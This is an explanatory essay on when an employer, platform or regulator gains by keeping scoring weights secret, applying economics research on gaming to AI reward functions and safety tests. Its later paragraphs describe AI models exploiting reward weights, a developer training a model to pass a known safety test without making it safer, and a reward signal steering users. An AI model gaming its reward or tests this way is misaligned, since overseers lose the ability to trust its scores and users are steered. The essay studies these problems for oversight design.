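People who know exactly how someone will score them can aim for the score instead of the result. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) collect several examples in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. The magazine U.S. News published the weights in its ranking of American law schools, and some schools cut their full-time places to raise students' median test scores or created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures. American hospitals avoided very sick patients after public report cards began to compare hospitals' results.

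An employer can benefit from being vague about which work it will reward. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks, both of which the employer needs, and slightly prefers the first. If each pays $10 an hour, the worker spends all ten hours on the first and earns $100. Now suppose the employer announces that a coin toss, held after the work is finished, will decide which task pays $20 an hour and which pays nothing. Ten hours on one task would earn either $200 or nothing, while five hours on each would earn $100 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will divide the time equally.

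Ederer and colleagues analyse a more general version, in which the employer chooses at random between two pay formulas that favour different tasks. The uncertainty makes the worker balance effort between the tasks, but the worker wants higher pay for bearing the risk. The researchers prove that published weights are better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker doesn't mind risk much, or if the employer has little need for balance. Secrecy can be better if the worker only slightly prefers one task, as in the coin-toss example.

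This method wouldn't work directly on an AI model in ordinary training, because the standard objective is to maximise the average reward, regardless of risk. Switching at random between two sets of reward weights would push the model towards the same behaviour as using their average. Keeping the weights secret wouldn't stop the model from exploiting them either, because it learns what scores well by trial and error.

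Secrecy is more useful against people. If sellers knew exactly what a shopping assistant's reward favoured, they could rewrite their product pages to match it. Google has had this problem with retailers manipulating its search results, and Ederer and colleagues report that it responded by revealing less about its algorithm.

If a developer knows exactly which questions are in a regulator's safety test, it can train its model to pass the test without making the model any safer. The regulator might therefore publish what the test measures but keep the questions secret and change them regularly.

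### What the public needs to know

The possibility of gaming doesn't justify keeping everything secret. Bloomfield mentions a study by Jin and Leslie which found that restaurants became cleaner when they had to display their hygiene scores. A restaurant improves its score mostly by cleaning its kitchen, whereas a hospital can improve its score by turning patients away. AI developers would risk less by publishing a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems than one that depends on a model's judgement of good advice, because the latter is easier to satisfy without helping anyone.

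People also have reasons unrelated to competition to want to know a training objective. An assistant that advises millions of people on money or health can affect them even if none of them would switch products after reading its reward function. If the function is public, journalists and researchers can read it on their behalf and ask, for example, why a company rewards longer conversations. They might also have warned OpenAI about the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's reward if they had known about it.

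Publishing the weights after a developer has retired a model would serve some of these purposes with fewer drawbacks. Sellers would find it harder to exploit the current assistant, and competitors would learn mostly about older methods. Rivals couldn't treat an old objective as a commitment. But users wouldn't learn that an assistant had steered them until after it had stopped, so a regulator would still need to see the current reward.
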